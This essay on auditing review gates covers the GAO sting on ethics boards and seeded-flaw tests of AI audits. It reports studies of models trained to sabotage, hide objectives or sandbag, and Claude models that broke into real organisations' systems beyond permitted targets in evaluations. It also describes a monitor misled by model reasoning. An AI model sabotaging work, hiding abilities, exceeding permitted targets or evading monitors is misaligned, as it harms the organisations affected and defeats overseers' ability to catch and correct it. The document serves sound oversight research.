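If 40 reviews in a row produce no change, the true share of reviews that lead to a change could still be as high as about 7 per cent, so a count of zero is a warning but not proof that the gate is useless. A developer with three major releases a year would need 13 years to log 40 reviews, so it should also log smaller decisions, such as whether to resume a paused training run. Reviewers could inflate the count of changes by starting with a harsh opinion, which is a good reason to keep the log out of their performance reviews.

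Outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case kept a log of this kind. The case argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals in secret. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), each reviewer wrote down their doubts after a first reading, and the team returned to the list after a six-week structured review. The list already contained many of the problems that the team later developed. It also helped the team find a few significant problems that its structured review had dropped, such as the case's focus on whether the model could scheme rather than whether it was inclined to.

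### Trace each requirement to a harm

For every form, meeting and test, the auditor writes down the harm it should prevent, how it would do so, and the last time it did. The last item matters most because an imaginative person can link almost any form to some harm.

In a Relias Media article, Lisa Lee, who oversees research integrity at Virginia Tech, suggests working from the other direction by listing the risks of recently approved studies and checking what the board asked the researchers to do about each one. If a questionnaire asks about suicidal thoughts, for example, the board should have made sure that a trained professional was available to step in. Doing both exercises reveals unaddressed risks and any requirements that don't correspond to a risk.

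Boards will get little help from the existing tools for rating their quality. Penn LDI reports that eight of the ten tools had no way to assess what happened to participants. The other two covered injuries, failures of consent and participants' own experiences. Those measures would be a reasonable place to start.

Some requirements, such as detailed minutes, prevent no harm directly. The auditor should keep them if people actually use the record.

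### The undercover submissions of 2008 and 2009

A seeded test is a deliberately flawed case submitted to a gate to see whether reviewers catch it. GAO ran the best-known one on ethics boards between January 2008 and March 2009, and Kutz (2009) described it to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

The investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address and a gel supposedly for helping women heal after surgery. The gel matched several of the FDA's published examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators left parts of the study plan vague, forged the lead researcher's CV and medical licence, and sent everything to three independent boards that seemed to require little paperwork.

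Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs, approved the study unanimously after asking for only minor edits, including a consent form readable at a fifth-grade level. The board didn't assess the risk further because the company claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance. The minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The plan mentioned animal studies, but the board never saw them.

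The other two boards did much better. One asked for the results of the animal studies, and its manager later called the plan "awful" and said she had worried about infection. The other wanted to see the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and its members voted unanimously to reject the study, which one of them called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators couldn't answer the boards' questions and withdrew. But none of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence.

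GAO also tested the government's checks by registering a fictitious review board with the Department of Health and Human Services. It advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent the board a study involving invasive surgery. The department then approved an assurance for the fake device company, which named the fake board as its reviewer. The three employees who handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month checked that the forms were complete but did not verify the information in them. Officials said that more checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because a later funding application would probably expose a fraud. Yet one of the boards that rejected the fake company's study said the assurance number had made the company look credible.

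Coast first presented itself as the victim. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trial Fraud Detected by IRB* reports Coast's announcement that it had discovered the fraud on 6 March 2009, ended the trial and alerted the authorities. But FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) explains that Coast had failed to determine whether the risks were minimised or reasonable. Coast agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to let no new participants into the roughly 300 it already oversaw. The FDA knew of no real study that lacked adequate protection and called its action precautionary. Coast soon decided to close and transfer its trials to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

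People in the field disagreed about what the GAO sting showed. In Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, whose company took over some of Coast's studies, blames "one bad apple" and says the system is working. Marjorie Speers, who ran the main accrediting body, replies that some university boards could have made the same mistake. Both had a commercial interest in their answer, and three boards are too few to show who was right. When one of three boards approves a bad study, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all boards that would do so runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. GAO also picked boards with light paperwork, and those boards may not be typical.

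GAO submitted only a flawed study, so its test could not measure how often a board rejects sound ones. A board that rejected everything would have passed. The test was more useful for showing that Coast had believed an important claim that anyone could check for free, a specific fault that it could have fixed.

A board can learn this without a federal sting. Jon Newlin, who directs operations for a research protection programme in New York, told Relias Media that an institution could run such tests itself if a few insiders knew about them and used the results only for improvement. Reviewers would also fear the test less, since a single failure could not close the board.

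### Planted flaws in AI audits

The nearest AI equivalent is to give auditors a model with a flaw deliberately trained into it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data, which supports giving outside assessors that access. However, a small part of the data explained the whole flaw, and real flaws may not be so easy to trace to the training data.

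*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested something much closer to a release gate, a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit, on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the saboteurs, because it lost evidence about the other two when it summarised thousands of records. Anthropic therefore learned which part of the audit it could not yet automate. However, the saboteurs made no effort to hide, and catching three out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29 per cent.

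Auditors have done worse against models that conceal their flaws. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's auditors had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. In the first round they classified one model correctly, missing one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagging the three that weren't. After they were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to estimate detection rates.

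*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI auditor on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The auditor identified the behaviour in about 36 per cent of attempts with basic tools and 58 per cent with the best additional tool. These rates are generous because it had ten guesses per attempt. The improvement from the additional tool largely disappeared on the models that were best at hiding their behaviour.

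*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an expert carried out ten safety projects honestly and then sabotaged new versions of them. Twenty-five people, with help from AI, audited the records for up to 90 minutes each. At one level of suspicion, they flagged 51 per cent of the sabotaged records and 31 per cent of the honest ones. At a lower level of suspicion, they flagged 82 and 73 per cent. Overall, they did not do significantly better than chance. Nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33 acts of sabotage. The best AI models probably did somewhat better than the people.

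All these rates depend strongly on how hard the planted flaws are to catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with inserted errors, and almost every reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. An organisation can therefore raise its score by planting easy flaws, so it should let outsiders choose some of the flaws and should report its results by difficulty.

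A test of a gate should also count false alarms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had Astra audit models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, but of the problems it reported that could be checked, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of those were real features of the models that were too small to count as problems. A person who has to read all of these reports might still miss the serious one.

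These experiments test auditors and their tools, but a release also depends on the people who act on the findings. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, found no published test of the human reviewers who follow up AI monitors' warnings. They propose planting flaws in the work AI agents submit and adding flawed proposals to the decisions managers are asked to approve. American airports already test screeners by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the regulator already knows. Reviewers who suspect a test may try harder than usual, so even a well-run programme probably overstates how much they normally catch.

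### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose a gate catches 12 of 20 seeded cases. Its estimated sensitivity is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent, so the gate might miss most dangerous cases or only about a fifth of them. If it caught 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50 to 70 per cent.

An organisation can collect these cases gradually by adding one or two a month to the normal workload. It should include some sound cases that look unusual, to measure false alarms. It should also ensure that an approved fake can never lead to a real experiment or release. Flawed cases should be fairly rare, because reviewers who expect one bad case in a thousand may look less carefully than the auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study, who were told that half the records were sabotaged.

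### Compare predictions with incidents

When approved work causes harm, the auditor checks what the reviewers predicted, which is easier if they gave a number. If a board approved 200 studies and gave each a 2 per cent chance of a serious injury, it should expect about four studies with such an injury. If there are 12, the board is almost certainly underestimating risk, since that many would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

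Anthropic made this kind of comparison after Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It concluded that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. It has now added one. In a simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

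The company also ran its new monitors on the old incidents. Most of the monitors would have caught them, but one set would have missed the worst because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as not real. Replaying old failures is an easy way to find flaws in a replacement before relying on it.

The comparison depends on how thorough the search for incidents is. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It did not include a group of records that contained a fourth incident, which occurred in January. The company noticed these records in August while collecting material for METR. A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

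Incidents can only reveal dangerous work that a gate let through. Nobody finds out what would have happened if a project that reviewers stopped had gone ahead, so the auditor still needs seeded cases or an experiment to measure how often reviewers stop safe projects.

### When a gate is worth its cost

An audit should also ask whether the gate does more good than harm. As before, *p* is the chance of danger, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate. Let *H* be the harm averted by stopping a dangerous project, *D* the cost of the delay that every review causes, and *C* the extra cost of stopping a safe project. The gate pays for itself if

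*p* × *s* × *H* > *D* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*.

The left side is the average harm the gate prevents per project, and the right side is the gate's average cost. The figures below are invented, except for the 60 per cent sensitivity carried over from the seeded cases.

| | Ethics board: frequent, small harm | AI developer: rare, very large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger (*p*) | 5 per cent | 1 in 1,000 |
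| Harm averted (*H*) | $20,000 | $1 trillion |
| Sensitivity (*s*) | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
| False-alarm rate (*f*) | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Delay cost of every review (*D*) | $300 | $50 million |
| Cost of a false stop (*C*) | $2,000 | $500 million |
| Average harm prevented | $600 | $600 million |
| Average cost | $490 | about $150 million |

The ethics board's gate has a small net benefit, but only if its sensitivity is above 49 per cent. That threshold is well inside the interval of 36 to 81 per cent, so the board can't yet tell whether its gate is worthwhile. It can find out by running more seeded tests and following up enough studies to estimate *p* and *H*.

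The conclusion that the developer's gate is a bargain depends on a guess about *p*, the chance of danger. The gate breaks even when *p* is 1 in 4,000. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the gate would prevent $6 million of harm at a cost of $150 million. Changing the sensitivity from 36 to 81 per cent only moves the break-even point from 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 5,400. To show from experience alone that the chance is below 1 in 4,000, developers would need about 12,000 releases without a catastrophe. The trillion dollars is also a guess, and anyone free to raise it can justify any gate.

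The developer can still choose between two versions of its gate without knowing whether these guesses are right. If both cost the same and stop the same number of safe models, the one that catches more dangerous models is better whatever the values of *p* and *H*.

If the more sensitive version also has more false alarms, the developer needs a rough estimate of how much worse it is to miss a problem than to raise a false alarm. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors could increase the share of sabotage they caught from 51 to 82 per cent, but false alarms on honest work would rise from 31 to 73 per cent. If 1 per cent of projects were sabotaged, this change would be worthwhile only if missing sabotage did more than about 134 times as much harm as a false alarm. A developer may well believe that about its most important safety research, but probably not about every minor experiment.

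### Remove or randomise what shows no effect

A requirement is a candidate for removal if it has changed no decisions, nobody can name the harm it was meant to prevent, and it has caught no seeded cases. A board can drop requirements it added itself, but not those set by federal rules. When the evidence is less clear, the board can apply the requirement to a random half of cases and compare the results.

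Most experiments on ethics review have only been proposed. The AEREO consortium, based at the University of Pennsylvania, brings together people who want to find out whether ethics oversight works. Penn Medicine's reading list on the subject has 12 entries, none of which is a trial. One entry, Resnik's *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness*, called for trials in 2015. Members of the consortium have also urged boards to become "learning systems" that collect data on their own performance and adjust to it.

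Trials that count injuries need thousands of projects, but boards could run smaller trials to test whether a review step achieves its immediate purpose. Suppose a board wants to know whether an extra round of edits to consent forms helps people understand them. If 70 per cent of participants understand the unedited form and 80 per cent understand the edited one, a trial with about 290 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Better understanding is the purpose of the edits, but it doesn't prove that anyone is safer.

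Seeded cases make experiments easier still, because the organisers already know the right answer and don't have to wait for an accident to reveal it. A developer could randomly assign flawed safety cases to reviewers with and without a new checklist. It would need about 80 cases in each group to have the same chance of detecting an increase in sensitivity from 60 to 80 per cent.

### The case against pruning

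The worst disasters are too rare to leave any data, so a vital safeguard and a useless one would have the same clean record. Nobody should therefore remove a safeguard against catastrophe merely because no catastrophe has happened. Reviewers can still test it on seeded cases and near misses, and a monitor that misses every planted escape attempt needs replacing however good its record is. But seeded tests cover only the dangers that somebody has imagined, so no audit can fully make up for the missing data.

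Another objection is that removing checks may eliminate protection nobody had noticed. If two checks catch the same 60 per cent of seeded cases, removing either one alone makes no difference, and an auditor could conclude that both are useless. Removing both would cut the gate's sensitivity to zero. The auditor should therefore remove one check at a time and repeat the seeded tests before removing another.

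A requirement that deters researchers from proposing risky procedures can look pointless, because reviewers seldom need to enforce it. Seeded cases can't measure deterrence, because the people who write these test proposals include the risky procedures on purpose. A board could instead tell a random half of departments in advance that it will drop the requirement for them, then compare the plans they submit with those from the other half. The comparison would need to run for several months, since people may take a while to change their habits.

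Removing a gate should require stronger evidence when a mistake would be harder to undo. A board can drop a redundant signature for six months and restore it if problems appear. A developer that stops isolating its most capable models from the internet may not be able to reverse the decision, so it should keep that safeguard even if years of tests have found nothing for it to stop.
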